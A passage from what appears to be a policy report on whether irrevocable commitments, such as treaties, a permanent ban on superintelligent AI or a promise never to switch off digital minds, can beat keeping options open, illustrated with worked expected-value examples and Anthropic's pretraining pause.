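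The other routes to transformation may be easier to stop. Most countries with a policy on heritable genome editing already forbid it, and uploading would need technology that nobody has. Anyone who concludes from the race between AI companies that humanity's transformation in general is inevitable is assuming that the other routes are like AI, where competition is strongest.

### Commitments that people want to be irrevocable

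People often bind themselves on purpose, although this report has so far treated losing a choice as a disadvantage. Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish its protection of human dignity, and most Germans would presumably not feel freer if parliament could repeal that protection. An irrevocable commitment can be good because other people can rely on it, because it protects those who make it from later temptation, or because its permanence is part of its value. Each of these reasons could matter for a transformation of humanity, and a critic could object that option value is biased against all of them.

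The economist Thomas Schelling explained the first in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), arguing that a bargainer can become stronger by giving up freedom of choice. In the earlier example of two countries that could each transform all of humanity, both may rush because each fears the other will go first, and both then get 30. If a treaty made it impossible for either to go first, both could wait and get 60. Each country would lose the option to go first, but humanity would keep the more important option of deciding later whether to transform.

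Anthropic can end its pause whenever it likes. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company can check when pretraining would have started or will start, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. Anthropic has kept nearly all of its flexibility, so its rivals have little reason to slow down in return. Amodei would probably accept part of this criticism, since he says that only a law could bind everyone.

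The temptation to lift a pause is a reason to consider a permanent ban. The politicians Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's* (2026). Suppose that in the worked example the chance of a good outcome is only 30 per cent, and that *s* is the chance that people would lift the pause, or fail to keep it, after learning that the change was bad. A pause that people can lift is then worth 30 − 70*s*, and a ban that nobody can lift is worth 0, so the ban is better only if *s* is above about 0.43.

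A later Congress can repeal an ordinary law, so a real ban would reduce *s* but not to zero. This argument is also only partly compatible with the claim that the transition is inevitable. If rivals will bring it about whatever a country's parliament decides, they will do so despite a ban. A permanent ban is useful when people can't stop because they can't trust their own future decisions, but it is almost no use when the obstacle is someone it doesn't reach.

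The third kind of commitment is the hardest for the option argument. A society might create digital minds and promise never to switch them off. If it instead kept the legal right to delete them all after a bad report, it would have more flexibility, but the minds would live in fear, and few of us would admire a parent who had a child on those terms. The formula can represent some of this. If the society could end the transformation without loss, but keeping this power reduced the value of a good outcome from 100 to *G*, acting now would be worth 10 + 0.6*G* with the power and 30 without it. The irrevocable promise is therefore better only if *G* is below about 33, which means the insecurity would have to destroy about two-thirds of the value of a good outcome.

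The charge of bias is partly right. Quasi-option value can never be negative, so anyone who looks only at that number will always find something in favour of keeping a choice open. The full comparison can include the benefits of commitment, but only if somebody adds them to the outcomes, and economists studying forests and dams had little reason to. Some people would also reject the calculation with *G*, because they think the society owes the minds its promise for having created them, and that a right to live should not depend on whether the insecurity has destroyed more or less than two-thirds of some value.
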